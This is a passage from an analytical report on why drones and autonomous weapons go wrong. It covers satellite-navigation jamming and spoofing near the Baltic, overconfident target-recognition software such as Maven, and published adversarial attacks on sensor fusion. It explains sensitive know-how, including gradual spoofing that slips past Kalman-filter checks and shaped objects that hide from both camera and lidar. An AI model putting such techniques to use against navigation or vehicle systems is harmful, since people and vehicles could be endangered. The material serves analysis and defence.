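Deliberately guiding a drone to a particular oil depot would be much harder than pushing drones generally westwards. The spoofer would need to know the drone's actual position and route and keep adjusting the false signal, whereas pushing drones westwards requires only a false position east of their routes. Russia could plausibly do the latter, and the effect would look much the same as that of careless air defence.

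A British newspaper investigation traced the interference to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland*. But Kaliningrad is probably too far away to explain many of the incidents. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a transmitter on a 50-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres only if it is within about 70 kilometres, and Auvere is more than 500 kilometres from Kaliningrad. A transmitter in Kaliningrad could affect a drone flying higher over Lithuania, but a transmitter much closer to the Russian ports is a more likely source of interference for drones flying low near the Gulf of Finland.

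Most Western officials have described the incursions as accidents. On this view, Russia jams and spoofs satellite navigation to protect its ports, and drones that miss the ports come down elsewhere. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center had earlier told Defense News that the interference was meant to prevent strikes by weapons that use satellite navigation, according to Military Times. The Finnish finding fits this explanation better than the claim that Russia redirected the drones, because jamming alone cannot steer a drone to a chosen place. Russia's intent is still uncertain, since a commander who saw that the jamming sent drones into NATO countries might have been happy to continue.

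Herem listed mistakes in the drone's settings or technical faults as a possible cause, alongside Russian electronic interference and gunfire. His predecessor, Hanno Pevkur, urged Kyiv to tighten its control of the drones, and Poland's defence minister said Ukraine "must be more precise". The Varėna drone suggests that problems sometimes began well before a drone neared its target. Varėna is roughly 700 kilometres short of Primorsk, so if the drone was heading for the port there, jamming near it is an unlikely cause.

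Russian officials and media have instead claimed that the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace, which the Baltic governments deny. Herem pointed out that only 39 drones out of thousands had entered Estonia, mostly for minutes, which would be strange if Ukraine had permission to fly there.

### What the wreckage can and cannot settle

The wreckage in Finland showed the type of drone but not the launch site. Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery* reports an estimated range of about 700 kilometres, and a Finnish expert, Colonel Jyri Kosola, concluded that the drones could not have flown from Ukraine. Another suggestion was that Ukrainians had smuggled them into Russia or Belarus and launched them there. The official statement in September said only that the drones "originated in Ukraine", which could mean that they were built there or launched from there.

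The surviving drone parts in Estonia have neither confirmed nor disproved Ukraine's assurance that it does not plan routes through the country. ComplexDiscovery reports that prosecutors closed an earlier Estonian case, from August 2025, because they could not establish the drone's route or who had caused it to reach Estonia, and that further evidence would have required help from Russia.

Broken parts rarely explain a wrong course, because a spoofed drone can fly off course with every part working. Investigators would learn more by comparing the positions the drone recorded with a radar track, if the drone kept a log and the log survived.

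| Cause | Drone's own log | Radar track |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | On the planned route | Off the planned route |
| Jamming | Satellite signal lost, estimated position near the route | Increasingly far from the estimate |
| Wrong route programmed | On the programmed route | Same path as the log |
| Damage from gunfire | Off the route, unable to return | Same path as the log |

Finland came closest to making this comparison. Its investigators combined technical examinations with tracking data and information from Ukraine, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026). Jamming and wind are therefore the best-supported explanation for the drones that reached Finland. There is less evidence about the others, and no reason to expect a single cause. Herem said that nobody could give a substantiated explanation for one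 drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November.

Estonia recorded its entries on 12 days, but that clustering does not prove a common-cause failure either. The same jammer may have affected drones that crossed the border on the same night, but Ukraine also launches drones in large groups, so entries would cluster even if each had a separate cause.

### The Pentagon's trial in Alaska

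A year earlier, the US military had seen how hard it is to attack under jamming. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit held a four-day trial near Fort Wainwright, Alaska. Part of the trial was for Artemis, a project to find cheap one-way attack drones. The drones had to fly low for 50 to 300 kilometres or more and work without satellite navigation, according to the unit's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025).

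Officials wanted to know whether the drones could find, track and hit a target while soldiers disrupted the drones' navigation and radio signals. Five companies brought drones or radios to the range, but only two of the four Artemis contractors, AV (formerly AeroVironment) and Dragoon, attended. AV brought a rail-launched prototype that could navigate without satellites. Dragoon's drone, Sender, took off vertically.

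Military Times (2025) reports that on the second day of the trial, AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill, while Dragoon's flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Both were coming closer to their targets by the end. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said it was too early to say what caused the failures because the jamming and software bugs were hard to tell apart.

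AV's drone did not depend on satellites but still could not find its target under jamming, so some other part may have relied on a signal the soldiers were disrupting. The drone may also have been immature. C4ISRNET (2025) reports that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory and that some of the trouble had nothing to do with jamming.

The jamming was also weaker than a modern enemy's. Much of the soldiers' equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan. The jamming had so little effect on the drones' control links that the testers turned to satellite navigation. A drone that had passed this trial might still have failed near Ust-Luga. Better trials are hard to arrange in the United States, because jamming GPS can disrupt airliners and nearby towns and needs approval from several agencies. Emeneker had wanted to test in Ukraine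 but could not get permission.

The other two Artemis contractors were working with Ukrainian drone makers, and one of these pairs had already met its test requirements while flying in Ukraine. In October 2025 the software company Auterion (2025) announced that it had completed the project with a drone that can fly 1,000 miles, carry a 40-kilogram warhead and use a camera to navigate and aim. This is the company's description of its own product, but it suggests that the Alaska failures happened more because the two designs were immature than because of a limit on what is possible.

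### Navigating with less help from satellites

One remedy is to keep using satellite navigation but with a better antenna. An antenna with several elements can combine their signals so that anything arriving from a jammer's direction cancels out. Four elements can usually cancel about three directions, so the drone depends on meeting no more than three strong jammers at once. Cancelling a direction may also block the signal from a real satellite in that direction. The extra electronics add cost, which is hard to justify on a decoy that Ukraine expects to lose.

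To detect spoofing, the Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance drone made by Krattworks, switches among four satellite services and compares the positions they give with data from its onboard sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. This comparison catches a sudden jump of 30 kilometres, but a slow shift is harder to detect. If the inertial sensors could be wrong by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes, the check has to tolerate differences of that size, so it will miss a false position that moves away more gradually. Many navigation systems also use the satellite position to correct the inertial sensors. If a slowly shifting false position passes the check, these systems adjust the sensors to match it, and the check is no longer independent. An enemy can also attack several sensors at once.

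A drone can navigate without satellites by matching camera images of the ground with stored images. The Ghost Dragon can navigate by landmarks in this way, which radio jammers cannot block. But matching depends on recent images and a clear view. Snow covers landmarks, cloud hides them, and open water in the Gulf of Finland has none. To save computing time, the software normally searches only the part of the map around the drone's estimated position. If the drone has already drifted 17 kilometres, its true position may lie outside the search area, and the software will find either no match or a wrong one. A wrong match is worse, because the autopilot steers by it as it would by a spoofed satellite signal.

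Camera guidance in the last part of the flight corrects a different error. It lets the drone find the target itself and hit a tank or a crane even if its coordinates are off by a few hundred metres. Navigation still has to bring the target into view. A camera that can recognise an oil tank two kilometres away can't find the intended one if the drone is 17 kilometres off course. If another oil tank is nearby, the camera could guide the drone into it, causing damage in the wrong country when the drone would otherwise have missed harmlessly. The drones in Latvia did damage oil tanks, but no published finding indicates that a camera led them there. Camera guidance may also use learned software, which can mistake one object for another even when the drone is in the right place.

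Ukraine could also program its drones to crash or disarm after too long without a satellite signal. This would protect neighbouring countries from some jammed drones, but Ukraine would lose others that would have reached their targets, since Russia jams most heavily around the places it most wants to defend. A spoofed drone would keep flying because its receiver would still register a good signal.

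## Target recognition software outside the conditions it was trained on

A drone that reaches the right place still has to recognise its target, and in newer weapons a learned component often does this. A US Air Force test showed that such a component can perform badly. In December 2021 a general said that an experimental program for recognising missiles had been right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence score was about 90 per cent. He did not describe the program as part of a weapon, but an autonomous weapon's decision logic would typically act on such a score.

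### What the Air Force tested

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes the general, Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first received oblique views from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson said the Air Force had "fed it the wrong training data", so engineers had presumably trained it on the oblique views. He did not say how many images they had used, or whether the program's errors were missed missiles, false detections or both. Air Force Times later described the figure as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson did.

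The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the angle may not explain the whole drop. It could still explain much of it. A missile 10 metres tall, raised for launch, shows 8.7 metres of its height to a camera looking down at 30 degrees (10 × cos 30°). At 85 degrees it shows only 0.9 metres, which leaves very little of the tall, thin shape that a network may rely on.

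Distribution shift, the difference between the data in training and the data in use, has a simple mathematical form. Let P(x, y) be the probability that an image x turns up with the correct label y. There is a shift whenever

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Training adjusts a network so that it makes few mistakes on average over P_train. If overhead views hardly ever occur in P_train, mistakes on them have almost no effect on that average, and the network's output for such views is largely a side effect of how it fits the other views. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, calls this kind of software brittle.

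### Why the confidence stayed high

A well-calibrated model is right on nine in ten of the calls it scores at 0.90. The model in Simpson's test was right on only about one in four, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Many recognisers produce their scores in a way that allows such a gap. The network computes a raw number z for each of its k labels and converts these numbers into scores that add up to one:

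p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_k))

Suppose there are two labels, "launcher" and "lorry", and the raw number for "launcher" is 2.2 higher than the one for "lorry". Since e^2.2 is about 9, "launcher" scores about 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. The formula only compares the labels with one another. A patch of trees can produce the same difference of 2.2 as a real launcher, and the formula does not lower the score when the picture is unlike any in the training set.

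Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing the raw numbers by a constant, which they choose by checking the scores against test images. Dividing by 2 would lower the 0.90 to 0.75. But a constant that suits oblique views may be wrong for overhead ones. In this two-label example, no constant could correct the overhead scores, because the winning label always scores at least 0.50.

Simpson said the overconfidence was "not the algorithm's fault". That seems fair regarding the angle, since nobody had trained the program on the right pictures. But if its scores came from a formula like this one, its designers had also chosen an output that could not indicate when an image was unfamiliar.

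### Three wrong attacks in four

Suppose a weapon attacks whenever the score reaches 0.90. The person who set that threshold expected about 10 wrong attacks in every 100. If only 25 per cent of these identifications are right, 75 attacks in every 100 are wrong.

A commander might decide that one wrong attack does four times as much harm as one correct attack does good. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the probability p of being right satisfies p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 0.80. If each correct attack counts as 1, a hundred attacks have a net value of 90 − (4 × 10) = 50 when p is 0.90, and 25 − (4 × 75) = −275 when p is 0.25. If the software reports 0.90 when the true probability is 0.25, the weapon will correctly follow a sensible rule and still do more harm than good.

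This assumes that the 25 per cent applies to the calls with high scores, but Simpson gave only overall figures. Results could also be worse on a real battlefield than in the test, because targets are rare among everything else a camera passes over. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would help if calls with higher scores were still more likely to be correct, but after conditions change, nobody knows whether they are until someone checks the calls against what was actually there.

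### Maven in snow and jungle

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images and other data. People check what the software finds and decide whether to attack; the software does not fire weapons. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow and other bad conditions, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

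A change of background can reduce accuracy as much as bad weather. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In the early trials, the software had labelled clouds as flying school buses and rocks as buildings.

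An average score can hide such a weakness. If a tenth of the test images show snow, a recogniser that scores 30 per cent on those images and 63 per cent on the rest averages about 60 per cent. A unit fighting in snow all winter would still have a recogniser that scores about 30 per cent.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to false alarms. According to the review, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, the hypothetical loitering munition at the start of this report would make 1,000 incorrect detections across its search area of 100 square kilometres. Maven's rate would not apply exactly, since it covers other kinds of images and objects, but a munition that could attack on its first detection would need a far lower rate.

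All these figures are now dated. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the wider Maven system has performed dramatically better since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no new accuracy figure for target recognition. Software can also outperform people in conditions that suit it. On one drone feed, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a strike, and Maven later detected him in the same video in under a second.

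### What is missing from the training data

Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Six viewing angles, four seasons, five kinds of terrain, three times of day, two sensors and ten vehicle types make 7,200 combinations, so an even split would give each one fewer than one and a half images. Real collections are much less even. Armed forces have a great deal of overhead imagery because they found it useful, but few pictures of Chinese or Russian missile launchers from other angles. The US Navy wiped the hard drives of its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission until Maven's staff asked for the data.

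Some of the most important cases are rare in training data. The law of war forbids attacks on surrendering soldiers, for example, but few training images are likely to show them. If 10 images out of 10,000 show a surrender, a network that gets all 10 wrong can still be 99.9 per cent accurate overall. Civilians pose a similar problem if most of the people in the images are fighters. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a company's 2020 video demonstration of software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

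Labels can be wrong too. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) gives the example of a turning point on a weapon's route that is labelled as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 metres high. The weapon could then fly into the ground even though all its parts were working.

Training labels can also go out of date. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. Air Force Times reported that people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed people, not AI, and there is no public finding that recognition software picked out the building. But if engineers had taken training labels from the same records, they would have trained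 a network to classify a school as a military site.

The enemy's equipment also changes. Maven's algorithms had trouble recognizing Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Missing a wrecked tank may do no harm, since it is not worth attacking, but the same weakness would matter if a working tank were covered by a home-made metal cage.

Popular Science, describing Holland Michel's UN report on data problems, gives the example of an infrared sensor that misidentifies a cluster of radiators as people. If no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after shots have been fired.

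### When another part of the weapon changes the picture

Target recognition software can end up outside the conditions it was trained on even if the weather and the enemy stay the same, because the rest of the weapon affects what each image looks like. Suppose engineers have trained the software on images of tanks 60 to 80 pixels long, and a tank appears 70 pixels long when the drone flies at 700 metres with its camera pointing 45 degrees down.

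If the autopilot flies 100 metres too high, the tank's image shrinks to about 61 pixels. If the gimbal, the motorised mount that aims the camera, points 5 degrees too shallow, the image shrinks to about 64 pixels. Either error alone leaves the image inside the training range. Together they put the tank about 1,245 metres away instead of 990, and the image shrinks to 56 pixels, which is outside that range. Both errors may be within the tolerances the two manufacturers promised, and the network has not changed.

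Accuracy would not drop sharply at exactly 60 pixels, and engineers routinely resize training images to widen the range of sizes. But other parts of the system can alter more than size. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Change elsewhere in the weapon | Effect on the recogniser's input |
|---|---|
| The drone flies at 40 metres a second at dusk, and the camera lengthens its exposure to 1/25 of a second | The ground smears by 1.6 metres |
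| A worn gimbal swings at 20 degrees a second during an exposure of 1/100 of a second | At a range of one kilometre, the picture smears by 3.5 metres, about half the length of a tank |
| A weak radio link forces heavy compression of video sent to a recogniser on the ground | If only the average of each 8-pixel block survives, a 24-pixel vehicle is three blocks long |
| A hot processor slows from 30 images a second to 10 | A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second jumps 1.5 metres between images instead of half a metre |

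Some of these changes occur together. Heat like that in the Mojave could slow the processor, add noise to the camera's images and weaken the radio link, so the recogniser would receive fewer and worse images. An accuracy test on stored images would not detect these effects.

A faulty update can also corrupt the recogniser. Nagy and Miller describe a ship that downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The transfer breaks off several times and the checks that should confirm it are lost, but the crew believes the update has worked. Nobody aboard can then predict how the weapon will behave, even though the developers' copy is intact.

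### Camera guidance in Ukraine

Camera-based terminal guidance takes over for the last part of a drone's flight. In the simplest version, an operator marks a target on the video and the software steers the drone towards it, even if jamming then cuts the radio link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls such functions "last mile targeting". Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here, because a person has selected the target.

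The software may compare the marked patch with each new image and steer towards the best match. This needs little or no training data, but the patch soon goes out of date because the target looks eight times as wide at 50 metres as it does at 400. If the software keeps updating the patch, small errors accumulate and it can end up tracking the background. A learned recogniser handles changes in size better, but it is again vulnerable to distribution shift, and it makes it technically possible for the drone to choose a target itself.

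In a Military Times article that Air Force Times carried in 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in a massive offensive, where vehicles are in the open. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate of misses, not a controlled measurement. He gave no rate for false locks, which are more serious because they could kill a civilian, whereas a missed tank usually just wastes a Ukrainian drone. He said that because of this risk, his company always leaves the final strike to an operator's command.

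American experience has been similar. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, write that autonomous drones from US start-ups were error-prone in Ukraine and that fairly basic jamming defeated them. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with Manson, describes an attempt to move Maven's recognition software on to drones. Engineers fed it a huge amount of data on Chinese warships, but in a 2025 demonstration it only sometimes recognised a destroyer. Manson says target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". She also blames algorithms that arrived late, rivalry between offices and the difficulty of fitting one program to many kinds of drone.

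Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one military AI system does not always apply to another. Their point applies here because Maven's old score in snow does not predict how well a drone will follow a truck that an operator has already marked.

### The Bumblebee tests of July 2026

The Bumblebee V2, made by the US company Perennial Autonomy, is a four-rotor drone that destroys other small drones by ramming them. Soldiers fly it towards a target and try to lock on. The US Army article *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* (Scher, 2026) reports that after lock-on, the software tracks the target and completes the collision under an operator's supervision. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reports that the software is also intended to detect targets autonomously.

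Army Rangers flew the Bumblebee V2 interceptor against target drones in Georgia on 8 July 2026 while reporters watched. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) reports that on one lower-altitude attempt the interceptor locked on to its target and then lost it. An operator explained that the software has trouble picking out a drone against trees, while a drone higher up stands out against blue sky. A few metres of altitude can therefore change the background as much as the move from Afghanistan to the Philippines. A handful of times, the interceptor flew close to the target and missed before it succeeded.

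Small targets make this harder. In a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a drone 30 centimetres wide spans about 3 pixels at 100 metres and 17 at 20 metres. The Bumblebee also has about as much processing power as a small mobile phone, which limits the size of the neural network it can run.

The general in charge of the programme calls the Bumblebee "reliable" in Scher's article. His senior enlisted adviser, Kellen Rowley, told reporters that the technology had improved markedly but was "definitely not there yet". Neither gave a success rate, but Rowley's description fits better with what Janes saw.

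Officials also reported significant improvement over nine weeks of evaluation. Soldiers' feedback helped, and so did changes outside the recognition software. The first version had a fixed camera, while the second has a gimbal, extra cameras and automatic speed control for the final approach. The gimbal steadies the camera, which gives the software better pictures, so it may account for some of the gain in recognition.

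The Rangers were experienced pilots, which Rowley said removed one variable and let the test concentrate on the automation. But a skilled pilot may also learn to approach from below, with the target against the sky, and so hide the software's weakness. Rowley wants novices to fly the next assessment. That would be a better test, because the product's main selling point is that it needs no expert. Roaten (2026) reports in *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* that in July the Pentagon had not decided whether to move the Bumblebee to the next stage and had placed no orders under a contract worth up to $500 million.

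### Which remedies work

Training on more data has helped. In early 2022 Maven's software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Manson describes how its staff gathered new satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, retrained the algorithms overnight and began to find vehicles. This worked because they had a long line of tanks to photograph and people to check the results. A drone that meets a new vehicle for the first time has neither. The figure of under 30 per cent in snow, published two years later, suggests that fast retraining did not solve the general problem. The case of the Chinese destroyers shows that even a large collection of data may not be enough.

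Artificial images can fill gaps in the training data where no photographs exist. A designer with a good three-dimensional model of a launcher can render it from overhead as easily as from the side, which might have prevented part of the Air Force's failure. Defense One says researchers increasingly use such images, but it reports no test of whether they would have fixed this program. Artificial images also introduce their own distribution shift, because rendered snow, for example, looks slightly different from real snow, and they include only the variations their designers thought of. The only convincing check is to test the software on real images that were not used in training.

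Another remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The software can measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images and block the attack if the distance is too great. Suppose the recogniser is right 90 per cent of the time on familiar views and 25 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and the check rejects 90 per cent of unfamiliar views and, by mistake, 5 per cent of familiar ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 identifications that would otherwise lead to an attack.

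| Unfamiliar views | Check | Attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No | 1,000 | 425 | 43% |
| Half | Yes | 525 | 85 | 16% |
| All | No | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |
| All | Yes | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The check prevents most wrong attacks in both cases. But if the whole battlefield is unfamiliar, three-quarters of the attacks that still go ahead are wrong, and the weapon is nearly useless. The check also needs its own threshold, which engineers must set without knowing what the unfamiliar views will look like.

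Commanders could instead restrict where the weapon operates. Manson reports an argument that in a declared war zone at sea, once civilian ships have had time to leave, software may only need to detect that something is there. Recognition becomes much easier, but the weapon then depends much more on navigation keeping it inside the zone, on civilians having left, and on friendly ships staying out or identifying themselves.

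The consequences of holding fire depend on the weapon's task. A loitering munition can circle and view the target from another angle, and a Bumblebee that misses can make another pass. An interceptor facing a drone seconds from its target has no time for a second attempt, so holding fire may let the drone through. An enemy can also deliberately make its vehicles look unfamiliar, and covering a tank with an unusual tarpaulin might then be enough to prevent an attack. Ukrainian makers leave the decision on doubtful targets to an operator, but the operator needs a working video link, which jamming may already have cut.

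## Experiments that deceive several sensors at once

A weapon with several kinds of sensor should be harder to deceive than a weapon with one, because a trick that works on a camera may not work on a radar. How much harder depends on sensor fusion, the way software combines the sensors' data into one estimate. The best public evidence comes from experiments on self-driving cars, which use cameras, radar, satellite navigation and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). In most of these systems, fixed equations estimate the car's position and neural networks recognise obstacles, and the software's output controls the steering without a human decision.

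### How fusion weighs and rejects readings

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found that 14 of 18 recent research papers on fused positioning used a Kalman filter. This is a fixed procedure that keeps a running estimate of the position, together with an expected error. When a reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. For position along a single line, the fraction is

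K = P / (P + R)

where P is the square of the estimate's expected error and R is the square of the reading's. A reading therefore counts for more when it is precise or when the estimate is uncertain. The software usually checks first that the reading is believable, and rejects it if it is further from the estimate than

1.96 × √(P + R)

Honest readings exceed this limit about one time in twenty.

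Suppose the expected error is 3 metres for a drone's estimate and 4 metres for a satellite reading. P + R is then 25, the limit is 9.8 metres and K is 0.36. The filter rejects a false reading 30 metres from the estimate, but it accepts a false reading 9 metres away and moves the estimate by 3.2 metres.

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a single false jump of 10 metres with ten steps of 1 metre that end in the same place. The drone's filter would reject the jump. If the false position moves only 1 metre with each reading, the filter's estimate follows it, staying within 2.8 metres. After 100 readings the estimate is 98 metres wrong, and the filter has not rejected any of them because it compares each reading with its own estimate, which the earlier false readings have already moved.

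A second sensor that isn't being deceived can prevent a false reading from shifting the position estimate, but only while its own measurements have low uncertainty. Suppose the drone also finds its position by matching camera images to a map, which works well over a town and badly over snow. The table shows what happens when a false satellite reading is off by 10 metres.

| | Over a town | Over snow |
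|---|---|---|
| Expected error of the estimate | 1 m | 8 m |
| Limit for accepting a satellite reading | 8.1 m | 17.5 m |
| Weight of an accepted satellite reading | 6% | 80% |
| Effect of the false reading | None, the filter rejects it | The estimate moves 8 m |

After the drone accepts the false reading over snow, its expected error falls to 3.6 metres. When the snow ends, the camera again gives the correct position to within a metre. That position is 8 metres from the drone's estimate, and the filter now accepts only readings within 7.3 metres, so it rejects the correct reading.

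### Taking over a car's position estimate

Shen and colleagues found this effect in Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's filter combines satellite positions, motion sensors and a lidar that matches its scans to a map. The researchers searched for the most damaging false satellite positions an attacker could send in ten seconds. With artificial, noise-free data, the position estimate never moved more than 8 centimetres, because the lidar kept correcting it. With data from a real drive, 14 per cent of the ten-second periods allowed errors of more than two metres. In those periods the error grew exponentially until the filter began to reject the lidar as the faulty sensor. The main causes were low confidence in the lidar position and in the filter's estimate.

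Their attack waits for such a moment and then increases the false shift. Given two minutes on any of six recorded drives, it moved the estimate far enough to put the car off the road at least 97 per cent of the time, and into the oncoming lane at least 91 per cent of the time. Those figures use the attack settings that proved best for each drive in hindsight. With settings chosen from other drives, the averages were 84 and 81 per cent. Fusion did protect the car against random false positions, which succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time.

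The error also affected the steering. The car moves in the opposite direction to the false shift, like the spoofed drone described earlier. When the researchers included Apollo's steering control in the test, which they did on one drive, the attack's success rates fell by only one and three percentage points. In a simulator running the complete software, the car hit a road barrier or a stop sign. Obstacle recognition did not prevent the collisions, because Apollo relies on the position estimate alone to keep the car in its lane.

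Nobody tried the attack on a real car, partly because the law restricts satellite spoofing. Apollo was the only commercial-quality system whose software the researchers could obtain, but they also tested an open-source filter designed for drones, using data from a car. Even random false positions put its estimate off the road 96 per cent of the time. Without an attack, its estimate was off by more than a metre, which suggests that a less accurate system is easier to deceive.

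### One object that two sensors miss

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) deceived two sensors with a single object, whereas a false satellite signal directly affects only one. They used a computer to change the shape of a traffic cone by a few centimetres until the neural networks for both the camera and the lidar failed to detect it. A change of shape alters both the camera image and the laser scan, while paint would not have worked because it hardly affects the scan. The two sensors work on different physical principles, but they share a cause of failure because they observe the same object.

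Both networks missed the altered cone in all 100 recorded road scenes, while random dents of similar size fooled them 8 per cent of the time. The researchers counted a success only when both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it.

Evidence from physical objects is more limited. A lidar on a real vehicle detected a full-size altered cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. The test of camera and lidar together used a model road at about one-seventh scale, where the software missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and an ordinary cone at 1. With so few positions, the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. In a simulator, Apollo stopped for an ordinary cone every time but drove into the altered cone on all 100 runs, because the software never detected it and so the planner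 did not brake.

The attackers had full knowledge of the networks they were deceiving, but objects altered to deceive one pair of networks also deceived other pairs about 75 per cent of the time. All the systems tested used written rules, not a neural network, to combine the two sensors' results.

### More sensors and learned fusion

Later researchers extended both kinds of attack. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. Adding radar therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible.

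In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a laser to insert false points into a lidar's scans. Earlier attacks of this type worked mainly in places with few landmarks, because walls and corners normally keep the position estimate correct. The new attack's false points all pull the estimate in the same direction, so the errors build up instead of cancelling out. In a real setting full of landmarks, the attack disrupted a system that combines lidar with motion sensors. An error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

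Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems in which neural networks combine camera and radar data. They altered recorded data from one sensor at a time. Heavy blurring of the camera images cut the two object detectors' accuracy scores by about a quarter, while removing 70 per cent of the radar points cut the scores by less than 3 per cent.

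This apparently good result for radar has a worrying cause. The software typically uses the camera to identify possible objects, then keeps only the radar points that match one. This filters out false radar points, but it also discards real ones from any object the camera has missed. A weapon built this way would list two sensors in its specifications but depend mostly on the camera. The study did not examine how the errors affected steering.

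### What the tracker and planner do with an error

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to see which attacks could change what a vehicle does. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only four against fused sensors. Many attacks make a vehicle brake or swerve only if they last for several images and create an error close to it. The Apollo driving software, for example, smooths the paths of nearby objects and may not predict the movement of one that is barely moving, so a small error about a parked car may not change what the vehicle does.

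Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on recorded driving data:

- They changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker deleted the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the next stage to predict where the car was going.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The fused detector then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although the lidar's measurements were correct when it made them.
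- They shifted the car's own position by less than a metre. The software then predicted that another car would accelerate towards it.

These experiments demonstrated single cases and did not include a vehicle responding to the errors. But they show that an attacker may not need to hide or invent an object, because a wrong label or a late message can be enough.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that attacks on sign recognition could work every time against particular functions in commercial cars, but succeeded much less often overall than expected. One reason is that many of these cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attack must hide the sign in every image. If a pattern hid a sign in 95 of every 100 images, and the images were independent, it would hide the sign throughout 30 images only 21 per cent of the time. Successive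 images resemble one another, so the true figure would be higher, but the success rate for single images still overstates the danger. Memory could also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, since one detection might be enough.

### Patterns and decoys seen from the air

An attacker who paints a pattern on a tank to hide it from drones faces a similar problem, because the pattern is fixed while the drone's view keeps changing. In the earlier example of a tank that appears 70 pixels long from 990 metres, each pixel covers about 10 centimetres, and any finer detail is blurred. From 99 metres, each pixel covers 1 centimetre. The pattern has to deceive the network at both distances and everywhere in between, in changing light and from changing angles. If it fails for a moment, the tracker may lock on and keep the target.

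Changing an object's surroundings may also deceive sensors more effectively than altering the object itself. *OBJVanish* (2025) found in simulation that altering a single object did not reliably deceive different lidar detectors, while combinations of several objects deceived most of them. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on a drone's navigation in which projected light creates false landmarks for its downward-facing camera and makes it drift, mainly at low altitude or indoors.

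An inflatable decoy tank looks like a real one, so it can deceive without exploiting a flaw in a particular network, and it may deceive a person as well. Using different kinds of sensors helps to identify decoys. Suppose 10 real tanks and 30 decoys stand in a valley, and a drone's camera cannot tell them apart. Three in four attacks will hit a decoy. If an infrared camera rejects 27 of the decoys because they are cold, less than a quarter of attacks will hit a decoy. Decoys that also give off heat would cancel that gain.

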